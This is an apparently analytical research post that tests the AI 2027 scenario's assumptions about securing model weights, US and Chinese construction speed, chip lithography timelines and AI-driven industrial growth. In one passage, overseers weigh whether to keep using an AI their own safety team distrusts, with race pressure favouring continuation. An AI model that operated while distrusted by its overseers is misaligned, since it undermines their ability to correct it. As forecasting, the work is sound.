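| Late 2027 to 2028 | Level 5 | Level 5 during 2028 | Level 5 for weights, a few months before the US |

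Dean expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to raise the security of model weights from security level 3 (SL3) to SL5. Dean bases this partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where most participants thought SL5 would require government help and take more than six months. The polls support a minimum of six months better than an estimate of 12. Dean also assumes that AI will be superhuman at cybersecurity by then, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

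In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China secures its facilities first because it began centralizing its research in mid-2026 and put its main computers in one zone. OpenBrain has campuses across the country and can't simply disconnect them. After the theft, it closes most outside links but keeps the fast connections between its training centers, because cutting them would hold up its research. It protects those connections with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage because the Chinese zone has already cut its external connections.

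Secrets are harder to protect than weights. In Dean's forecast, a spy needs only about 1 kilobyte of data to steal them, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights, and around 1,000 employees could probably reproduce the most valuable findings from memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. In Dean's forecast, the American company reaches level 5 for secrets only after limiting access to about 100 people and moving its researchers to isolated sites. This part of the forecast most clearly needs new buildings, and Dean allows three to six months for it, with superhuman AI doing much of the surveillance.

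### What being late costs

The theft in February 2027 comes seven or eight months after OpenBrain reaches SL3. A 12-month effort to reach SL5 that began as soon as OpenBrain reached SL3 would have finished several months after the theft. To finish in time, the company would have had to start from SL3 in February 2026, when it was still at SL2.

A smaller effort might have been enough. After the theft, OpenBrain needs only about four months to close the connections that made it easy. If it had begun that work in October 2026, the transfer would have been slow and conspicuous. The most valuable measure in the story is therefore one of the easiest, and it required an earlier decision more than new construction.

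Before the theft, the Chinese project is about six months behind OpenBrain. By October 2027, the gap is about two months, and OpenBrain's overseers must decide whether to keep using an AI that the company's own safety team distrusts. The small lead is a strong argument for continuing. If it were still six months, they could pause for four months to investigate and still be two months ahead. China might have caught up somewhat without the theft, but the stolen model was good enough to triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so the theft probably explains much of the change.

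The result also depends on the assumption that reaching SL5 takes 12 months. If a state needed 30 months, the middle of Nevo's range, an effort that began after the theft would reach SL5 in August 2029, well after the takeoff in both endings. Nevo's program includes new data centers and Dean's mostly doesn't, which could account for much of the difference between their estimates. Security would also matter in a more cooperative future such as Plan A, where foreign inspectors would work beside the chips in audited data centers.

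### The government's record on secure sites

Most of the US government's recent large secure sites with public schedules belong to the nuclear weapons complex, which is run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has listed the department's contract management as high-risk since 1990. The table also includes the National Security Agency's data center in Utah, which handles no nuclear material.

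| Project | Plan | Result or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, Tennessee | $6.5 billion, by the end of 2025 (set in 2018) | More than $10 billion, early 2030s |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, South Carolina | About $4.9 billion, opening in 2016 (set in 2007) | Canceled in 2018, with completion estimated for 2048 at $17 billion |
| Plutonium pit plant, South Carolina | $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, 2032–35 (set in 2021) | $18 billion to $25 billion (2024 estimate) |
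| NSA data center, Utah | About $1.2 billion, October 2013 | About $1.5 billion, May 2014 |

The Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 site in Oak Ridge will replace wartime and Cold War buildings where workers handle enriched uranium for weapons and submarines. The first cost estimate, in 2004, was $600 million to $1.1 billion. In 2012, with the design well advanced, the contractor found that the equipment wouldn't fit unless the roof was raised about 13 feet. GAO put the cost of that mistake at $540 million. NNSA later split the plant into several buildings, so that only the most dangerous work would need the strictest protection. AI developers could likewise keep the hardened area as small as possible.

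The mixed-oxide plant at Savannah River was supposed to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. GAO reported in 2014 that a main reason for its rising cost was that the Department of Energy had approved the budget and schedule before the design was complete. NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Federal law requires the country to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030, but NNSA has conceded it will miss the date. In 2023 GAO found that NNSA still had no complete schedule or cost estimate for the whole effort.

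Pit production is a particularly discouraging case. Presidents of both parties have supported the program, Congress has funded it generously, and the builders started with a partly finished building, yet the program did not produce a factory within a decade.

The Utah data center went much better. The NSA needed it to store and process intelligence. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction, which began in January 2011 and took about 40 months, roughly seven more than planned. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that ten electrical failures in 13 months had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening. The center's 65-megawatt capacity was large for its time but about a third that of the first two buildings at Stargate's Abilene campus, which took 15 months to build. Secrecy may explain part of the difference in construction time, but so may government contracting and the much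 greater hurry in 2024.

### Is secrecy or plutonium to blame?

Defenders of a faster forecast can reply that the weapons plants are slow to build because they handle plutonium, which is toxic, can catch fire, and can start a chain reaction if workers put too much of it in one place. The plants need sealed workstations, special ventilation and walls that survive earthquakes, and the builders have to document the safety of each. A data center does not need any of this, even if it is secret.

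NNSA's own record supports the reply. Its Kansas City plant makes the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, and much of that work is classified. A private developer broke ground on a replacement plant in 2010, and NNSA had finished moving in by mid-2014, roughly on schedule. NNSA struggled with its uranium and plutonium projects, but it was able to get a large secure factory when it leased a fairly conventional building.

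Classified cloud services are an even closer comparison. Amazon won a contract in 2013 to build a private cloud for the CIA and had it running in 2014, despite a legal challenge from IBM. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg that the work had taken 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa.

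Amazon plans a much larger project. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 GW of computing capacity for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $30 billion that Dean's figures imply. The comparison is rough because some of the capacity is for unclassified work, but it suggests that secure facilities need not cost several times as much as ordinary ones.

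These services run finished models for customers whose staff already have clearances. They don't have to accommodate hundreds of researchers who change the model daily, and nobody has shown that they meet SL5. Official secrecy rules don't guarantee that level of security either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of files from the NSA. The cloud cases are good evidence that a government that started with existing computers could have a secure place to run a frontier model within about 18 months. For a new campus that also trains models, Nevo's estimate of two to three years seems reasonable but could be optimistic, since the smaller Utah center took more than three.

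### Accrediting rooms and clearing staff

A company that wants to build a room for classified work needs a government sponsor. A government accrediting official also has to approve the security plan before construction and inspect the finished room. Contractors commonly allow a year or more for design, construction and approval. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief accredit its rooms, which would avoid the wait for government accreditation but remove an independent check.

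Clearing the staff takes almost as long. In 2024 the government needed about eight months on average for a top secret clearance, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. Its target was under four months. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's staff two months, which is believable for a few hundred people if the government puts them ahead of everyone else. Two months would be much harder to achieve for the thousands of technicians and construction workers that a new campus needs.

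Citizenship is a bigger obstacle than speed. Foreign citizens generally can't get a top secret clearance, and Thiergart says they make up a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies, including some the companies can't replace. Thiergart also doubts that many engineers would move to a remote desert site. The SL5 draft replaces clearances with five levels of private vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet people well enough without government powers.

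An eight-month wait for security clearances does not delay a two-year construction project if people apply at the start. The wait matters more in an emergency, when a government wants to secure an existing company within weeks. Officials would then have to let uncleared researchers keep working or lose some of the people who understand the model best.

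## China's record as a builder

China is the obvious candidate to catch up in an AI race by building faster. In 2025 it added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States, and it is building about half of the world's new nuclear reactors. But it has built chip factories no faster than Taiwan has, and it can't yet make the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its building speed would therefore help more in a race limited by electricity than in one limited by advanced chips.

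### Reactors, power and factories

| Project | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large reactor | 5 to 7 years | Under 5 years (Shin Kori 1, South Korea), 10 years (Vogtle 3, United States) |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW (United States) |
| Fab, start of construction to production, 2010s | 675 days | 642 days (Taiwan), 918 days (United States) |
| Tesla car factory, groundbreaking to first deliveries | About 12 months (Shanghai) | About 21 months (Texas) |

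China had 36 reactors under construction in May 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). Its reactors took an average of six years to build between 2012 and 2021, compared with about nine worldwide. Recent build times are similar. Zhangzhou 2, which joined the grid in 2025, took 62 months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Taipingling 2 took 69 months to deliver its first power, based on the dates in Dalton (2026), *China's Taipingling-2 Supplies First Electricity To Grid*. South Korea built Shin Kori 1 faster, in 56 months, but China is unusual in how many reactors it can build at this speed at once.

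The Tianwan plant, where AI 2027 puts China's AI zone, is a typical case. Russia and China agreed to build units 7 and 8 in June 2018, and work on unit 7 began in May 2021. World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026) reports that unit 7 entered commercial operation on December 1, 2026, after 67 months of construction and eight and a half years after the agreement. Commissioning was slow, as crews finished testing the reactor at working temperature and pressure in December 2025 but didn't load the fuel until August 2026. Unit 8 is due in 2027 and will make Tianwan the world's largest nuclear plant, at more than 9 GW.

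Nuclear power is a small part of the generating capacity China is building. Of the 543 GW that China added in 2025, 315 GW was solar and 119 GW was wind, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). About 93 GW was coal and gas, which can run day and night. The coal and gas alone exceeded the 86 GW of all types that American developers planned to add in 2026.

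Electricity use is a better measure than capacity, because solar panels produce nothing at night. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that consumption grew 5 percent in 2025, to 10,368 terawatt-hours. That increase averages about 56 GW over the year. Dean's compute forecast has AI data centers worldwide adding 33 GW in 2027, the scenario's busiest year. China absorbed more new demand than that in 2025, which was an ordinary year.

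China also seems to have a growing surplus of generating capacity. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that capacity at the end of October was 10.9 percent higher than a year before, while generation by the larger producers had grown only 1.8 percent over the first ten months. The average plant ran for 214 fewer hours than in the same months of 2025. Part of that decline comes from the growing share of wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than other plants, so the surplus is smaller than the gap between capacity growth and generation growth suggests.

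Much of China's wind and sun is in the west and north, far from the big cities. By the end of 2025 the country had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over very long distances, and could move 370 GW between provinces. Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* reports a planned 35 percent increase in this transfer capacity, which would bring it to about 500 GW.

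The most relevant case for robot factories is Tesla's plant in Shanghai. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. Its Texas plant took about 21 months. The Shanghai plant was simpler at first because it relied heavily on imported parts, but it still went from bare ground to finished cars in a year, faster than any American bomber plant in 1942.

Fabs are the exception to China's record of building quickly. In VerWey's data, as summarized by the translation site Chinascope, fabs in mainland China took an average of 701 days to build, slightly faster than in the United States but slower than in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. China's average fell to 675 days in the 2010s, still about a month longer than Taiwan's.

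### Why construction goes quickly

China builds reactors in batches of six to ten and uses standard procedures for design, licensing and construction. It also makes most of the main components at home. The World Nuclear Association argues that steady orders give suppliers a reason to keep skilled workers and invest in their factories. As an industry group, it has an interest in recommending steady orders, but the argument fits what happened at Vogtle, where the crews dispersed when there was no further reactor to build.

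State banks lend to state-owned builders at low rates, and short schedules further reduce the interest they pay. If spending is spread evenly, interest adds about 9 percent to the construction cost of a plant built in five and a half years with money borrowed at 3 percent, and about 43 percent for a plant built in ten years at 7 percent. A fast builder can therefore afford the next project more easily and keep building plants in batches.

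Land and power lines rarely delay projects for long. The state owns urban land, and local governments can requisition farmland for development. One state-owned company, State Grid, runs the network in most of the country and can plan a line together with the power plants at its end, which no single American body can do. State Grid intends to invest up to 4 trillion yuan, or more than $550 billion, between 2026 and 2030, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*.

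Chinese courts seldom stop a project that the government wants, but protests sometimes do. In August 2016, thousands of people demonstrated against a proposed nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in Lianyungang, where the Tianwan nuclear plant is located, and the city suspended the plan within days. The central government has also limited nuclear construction. It stopped approving new reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and for years it has held back inland plants.

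The best-known explanation of China's speed is in *Breakneck*, a 2025 book by the technology analyst Dan Wang, which contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society". China's leaders promoted engineers to the top of government from the 1980s, and by 2002 all nine members of the Communist Party's highest committee had trained as engineers. In the United States, every Democratic presidential and vice-presidential nominee from 1984 to 2020 had attended law school. Wang argues that engineers want to build things and lawyers are good at stopping them. His favorite example is high-speed rail. In 2008, California's voters approved a line from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and China started building one from Beijing to Shanghai. The Chinese line opened in 2011, while California's still carries no passengers.

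In *Empire of Engineers*, an excerpt from *Breakneck*, Wang (2025) argues that America could learn from China's engineers, but that their habit of treating society as another engineering problem has a human cost. The book's main examples are the one-child policy and the zero-COVID lockdowns.

Critics think the contrast is too neat. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) calls it "a false dichotomy", because law is part of what makes American capitalism work. It points out that Americans made the same argument about Japan forty years ago, when the sociologist Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One* was popular. Japan's economy then stagnated. A review in The Wire, an Indian news site, objects that the idea's elegance is a way of avoiding politics, class and state violence. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'* compares Wang's enthusiasm to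 that of the American journalist Lincoln Steffens, who returned from Bolshevik Russia in 1919 saying he had seen the future and it worked.

Wang's theory doesn't fit the construction times very well, which is a more serious problem for forecasting. Japan and Taiwan have independent courts and build fabs faster than China. South Korea was already a democracy when it built a reactor in 56 months. All three have recent experience building the same thing many times, as does China. The United States mostly lacks that experience outside of data centers and solar farms. The theory better explains power lines and railways, which cross thousands of properties, so many people can object. A data center on one site has fewer neighbors, which may be why American companies have built them quickly.

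### Failed fabs and empty data centers

The same system also builds things that nobody can use. Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, started in Wuhan in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan, almost $20 billion, on fabs for advanced chips. Its founders had no real experience in the industry, but the local government backed them. They recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. In December 2019 they celebrated the arrival of a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, and within weeks they mortgaged it to a bank. The district government disclosed in mid-2020 that the project was running out of money and took it over that autumn. HSMC had never made a chip when the government sent the remaining staff home in early 2021.

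Local officials could get HSMC land, buildings and even a scarce machine by approving or paying for them, but they could not supply the hundreds of engineers it needed who had run that kind of production line before.

The national government's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, had a serious corruption problem. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained its president, Ding Wenwu, and several executives from the firm that managed its money. A court later gave a suspended death sentence to the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had backed. The corruption didn't stop the program. The fund also helped finance YMTC, which became a competitive maker of memory chips, and it raised a third round of about $48 billion in 2024.

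Data centers are the closest parallel to the AI scenarios. In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program that directs data centers to eight regional hubs, several in western provinces with cheap power. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and companies that had never run a data center rushed to build them for AI, partly to get subsidies and partly because officials needed growth after the property market collapsed. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in two years. It also cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused.

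Many of these centers had the wrong chips or were too far from their customers to respond quickly. Some operators didn't know how to keep thousands of chips working together. Demand has since grown, at least in the better locations. In Guizhou, one of the western hubs, electricity use by internet data services rose 95 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global.

The wasted halls may be useful in an emergency, because a hall that already has power and cooling can take new chips much sooner than a bare site can. Intel's finished shell in Arizona similarly saves time on a new fab. China's government would probably have more such halls available than the American government would, but it would still need to find the chips.

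### The lithography test

China can't easily make the most advanced chips, mainly because of lithography machines. Its best chips come from imported immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through water and can reach the 7 nm generation by printing a chip layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, but only ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has not let any into China. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers.

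The AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, estimated in June 2026 when Chinese companies could replace these machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* defines success as large-scale commercial chip production, because a machine that makes a few chips in a laboratory changes very little. Each of its two methods takes a Chinese starting date and adds the time that ASML or the wider industry needed.

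The first method compares whole industries. The world's chipmakers began commercial EUV development in 1997 and were making 5 nm chips with it in 2020, 23 years later. If China's effort began with the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, the same pace would bring it to that point in 2038, or in 2044 if the serious work began only in 2021. The second method compares machines. The AI Futures Project judges that China's 2025 EUV prototype is similar to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5 nm production.

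| Milestone | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips, in large-scale use | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips, in large-scale use | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The AI Futures Project recommends the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting estimates, and asks for strong justification from anyone who expects either in the 2020s. Each endpoint of these ranges comes from choosing a different pair of dates in what is essentially one company's history, so the ranges are not probability intervals and the true uncertainty is wider.

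There are good reasons to expect China to be faster than ASML was. It knows that tin droplets work for the light source, so it can skip the liquid xenon that ASML tried first. It has hired former ASML engineers, hacked ASML and bought used parts through intermediaries. It is also willing to pay whatever the project costs, and its chipmakers might want more than 100 machines a year, while ASML's first customers bought only tens. How much AI tools will help is one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

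Less experienced suppliers and reluctant customers would also slow China down. ASML's suppliers were already world leaders in lenses and lasers before the EUV work began, and most of their Chinese counterparts are much less experienced. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need. Toolmakers also have to improve their machines inside working fabs, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none of that model.

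China's state-backed effort to build EUV lithography machines has reportedly had mixed results. Reuters, in an article reposted on SemiWiki, described a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Reuters said the government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if it makes chips by 2030, high-volume production could come much later. ASML took more than a decade to get there from its first demonstration tools.

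Many bolder claims have not come true. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody ever confirmed Chinese media reports that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026.

DUV is moving faster. In July 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese immersion DUV machines were in mass production, with five planned for 2026 and around 20 for 2027. An earlier report gave 2027 as the target for volume production, so this might justify making the DUV forecast about a year earlier. But these machines are for older types of chip, and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

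American Affairs (2026) argues, much more optimistically, that China's toolmakers are already ascendant and will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade. This may well be true of the machines that etch, clean and coat wafers, which Chinese fabs now buy in large numbers from domestic companies. But a fab needs all of its tools, so rapid progress on most of them doesn't help if lithography is the bottleneck. Memory is a second bottleneck, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

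China can build a fab in under two years, but it would probably have to wait more than ten years for domestic EUV machines to put in it, and faster construction would not shorten that wait.

### Could the Tianwan zone get its power and chips?

AI 2027's assumption that the zone has power at least a year before it has the chips is one of the best-supported parts of the story. Once both are running, Units 7 and 8 could supply about 2.2 GW, more than half of the 4 GW the zone draws in August 2027, without taking power from existing customers. The remaining 1.8 GW would have to come from those customers. That would inconvenience the region, but China's average power demand grew by thirty times that amount in 2025.

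The zone might need more than 4 GW, which is only 800 watts for each of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system drew about 560 kilowatts and had the computing power of roughly 300 H100s, or more than 1,800 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the zone would use about 9 GW, the entire output of the finished plant. It would actually use less, because newer Huawei chips are presumably more efficient and some of the zone's chips are Nvidia's. Still, China's abundant power is most valuable here because it allows a company to make do with worse chips.

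Skill at construction doesn't give China more chips. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, which comes from smuggled chips, older chips it buys, and domestic chips about three years behind the leading ones. The zone fills up mostly because the government sends it a growing share of that supply. That requires authority over companies more than skill at construction, as well as a government that wants to race. Kyle Chan, a China researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were pursuing several AI races at once, with less focus than American companies on reaching human-level AI.

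### A two-year race and a ten-year race

In a two-year race, China's speed at building reactors would be irrelevant, because even its fastest recent reactor took more than five years. Its spare electricity and half-empty data centers would help immediately, but only as much as its chip supply allowed. Its biggest advantage would probably be its existing factories. China made about 31 million vehicles in 2024, or roughly 2.6 million a month. At the conversion rate that AI 2027 estimates for American car factories, a tenth of China's car factories would produce about 260,000 robots a month, compared with 100,000 in the American case. China also makes more of the small motors and gears that robots need. Its lead in factories would matter more than the American lead in chips only once robots became important.

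Over ten years, the ability to keep building would matter much more. The 36 reactors under construction in May 2026 would all be finished and supplying about 39 GW, and China could have ordered and completed another batch or two. If the AI Futures Project's dates are about right, China would also have its own DUV machines for 7 nm chips by the end of a race that ran from now to 2036. It could make those chips in bulk and run them on plentiful power, but it would probably still lack EUV. Under Plan A, the delay is longer and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The forecast gives China a good chance of making its own EUV machines by then.

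## Whether advanced AI would speed up construction

People planned, licensed and built nearly all the slow projects in the historical record. This record may be a poor guide to an AI takeoff for two reasons. First, the takeoff may run on existing chips, so superintelligence could arrive before anyone needs a new factory. Second, capable AI could plan and license projects in days, and later direct robots to build them.

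AI could probably speed up the paperwork that much, but paperwork is a small part of most construction schedules. AI that did only the office work might shorten a four-year chip factory project by about a year.

### A takeoff on existing chips

According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, skeptics of a fast takeoff usually expect limited computing power to slow AI research, and factory build times and regulation to slow AI's spread through the economy. If both bottlenecks hold, each new generation of AI can't be developed until the economy has built the chips for it, and the takeoff lasts decades.

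AI 2027 rejects the first bottleneck. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Astral Codex Ten credits them with about half of the growth in AI since 2020. If AI finds such algorithms much faster than people do, it could become superintelligent in about a year, with the world otherwise unchanged, and factory build times would start to matter only after that.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they produce more than ten.

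The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90 percent for experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expresses the objection with a standard economic formula:

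Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of AI research labor, and α is the weight on computing power, which the note sets at one half. The parameter ρ measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed however many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI has suggested a ρ of −0.4, based on American manufacturing, which would cap progress at about six times today's speed. A ρ of −0.2 would cap it at about 32 times.

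Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. It adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade, which left room for fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving. The manufacturing estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by a factor of many thousands. Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone delivers the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

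Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs that AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. In their model, this happens without more chips or people if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising. Below 15 percent, continued acceleration requires building more computing capacity.

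Even above the threshold, construction would have some effect. In the formula, the maximum speed is proportional to K, so doubling the number of working chips doubles the maximum speed. A data center that opened halfway through a one-year takeoff could therefore speed up the second half, but its construction would have to be well under way when the takeoff began. The software-only argument is a good reason not to make the date of superintelligence depend on factories that nobody has started building, but it has little bearing on how quickly a superintelligence could get robots, weapons or power plants built.

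### The industrial explosion

Forethought uses the term industrial explosion for the stage when AI and robots build factories that make more robots and factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that economic and military pressure would make companies build factories faster, and that robots could work on them around the clock. It calculates that robots could earn enough to pay for doubling their numbers within months. If robots could eventually reproduce as fast as fruit flies, industry might grow at a similar rate.

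AI 2027's appendix goes further and describes hypothetical machines that could spread across the oceans like algae, doubling twice a day. Its forecast for 2028 is much slower, with the economy of the special zones doubling in about a year if it had to supply itself, and somewhat faster because it can buy from the ordinary economy.

The most detailed calculation, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), supports a similar figure. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, technology otherwise stays the same, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. Under those assumptions, the economy could double roughly every year. It can't grow this way today because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured as machines can.

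Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests how much slow construction would matter:

| Average wait before a new structure is useful | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. The last row therefore describes an economy that doubles in under a year and a half even though its factories take about four years to build. This is the best argument that construction delays can't prevent explosive growth. Reinvesting less would slow growth, and in one of the series' examples with a realistic level of consumption, the economy doubles in about 2.2 years.

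The calculation describes an economy that is already growing this way, with thousands of projects at every stage and some finishing every week, but a takeoff scenario depends on when the first projects finish. By Binder's own estimate, today's economy has the wrong mix of industries and would need several years to double its output once AI can do all human work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. This growth is much slower than the boom in AI 2027's zones.

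Delay also limits the benefit of better technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a model in which each unit of capital makes r units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes τ years to become useful. The growth rate g then satisfies g = r × e^(−gτ). If r is 0.8 and τ is 2 years, g is 0.38 a year. Making every machine twice as productive doubles r to 1.6 but raises g only to 0.54.

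The same part of the series assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and cuts construction times to the fastest anyone has achieved. It also leaves out order backlogs, so a large transformer counts as three months of factory work, although a buyer in 2025 waited about 30 months. Leaving out backlogs is reasonable for long-run growth, since factories can eventually catch up with demand, but it omits much of the delay a government would face in the first year or two.

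A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is complex and has long lead times. The series' author replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but had not investigated the question in detail. Chip production could still be slow to expand, because fabs depend on lithography machines from one company.

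At the other extreme, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The 92-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips more than triples each year. At that rate, AI in the same example would take over physical work after about 15 years.

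### The bottleneck formula

For a single project, a simpler formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is more useful:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of critical-path time that AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that share goes. The equation is the same as the one for AI research, with ρ set to −1, which means that extra planning can't make up for building work that hasn't been done.

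Suppose a new fab takes 48 months, slightly less than TSMC's first one in Arizona. Design, permits and contracts take 10 months, construction before the first tools arrive takes 18, and installing and testing the tools takes 20. AI without robots could speed up the first stage and perhaps four months of scheduling and troubleshooting in the later stages. The share of the work it could speed up, p, is therefore about 14/48, or 0.3. If AI does this work ten times faster, the fab takes 48 × (0.7 + 0.03), or about 35 months. Infinitely fast AI would save only one or two months more.

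| Share AI can accelerate (p) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 months | 35 months | 34 months |
| 0.5 | 32 months | 26 months | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 22 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 19 months | 9 months | 5 months |

Robots would help by increasing p. If they tripled the speed of the remaining construction work, the fab would take about 25 months. If AI also tripled the speed of installation and testing, the fab would take about 13 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that factories like this would start up roughly three times as fast. This would be difficult in a fab because AI would still have to wait for each round of test wafers, although it could learn more from each round and so need fewer.

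The formula can also mislead, because p depends on which steps are on the critical path. For the hypothetical data center that had to wait for its transformers and opened in month 34, instant permits would save no time. Only the 4 months of testing count toward p, so p is 4/34, or 0.12, and making testing ten times faster would move the opening up to about month 30.

### Testing the fivefold assumption

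AI 2027 assumes that superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. For a speedup of 5, (1 − p) + p/s has to equal 0.2, where p is the share of the critical path that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster it completes that share. Solving for p gives p = 0.8 / (1 − 1/s). AI would therefore have to accelerate at least 80 percent of the critical path, even if it did that work instantly. The required share rises to 89 percent if AI does the work ten times faster, and to 100 percent if it does the work only five times faster.

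In a ten-month conversion, the steps that AI can't speed up could therefore take at most two months. A single essential machine with a three-month delivery time would make the assumption false, unless the AI could take one from another factory or redesign the robot so that it wasn't needed. A superintelligence might be very good at both, and a government could help by ordering other factories to give up their machines.

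Astral Codex Ten compares the three years Willow Run took to reach a bomber an hour with one year for a superintelligence, but expresses skepticism about the one-year figure. Even that threefold speedup would require AI to accelerate at least two thirds of the critical path.

Modern refit times make the assumption look more plausible. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that a car company can refit an American assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. Converting a plant five times as fast as Willow Run would take about seven months, so if the scenario's baseline is wartime bomber production, ordinary managers may already be able to work as fast as it requires. But if the scenario means five times as fast as a modern refit, the work would have to take five to nine weeks, which is much harder to believe.

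The supply of parts may limit robot production more than the number of plants does. By Denain and Rivière's count, a humanoid robot needs about six planetary reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at heavy joints. The world makes around 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If the scenario's million robots a month were all humanoids, they would need 72 million a year, or 24 times current production. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in supply plausible by 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

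Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 plausible, and say that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. In AI 2027, production reaches 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers, so superintelligent managers should do better, but they would have to exceed the optimistic estimate two years early.

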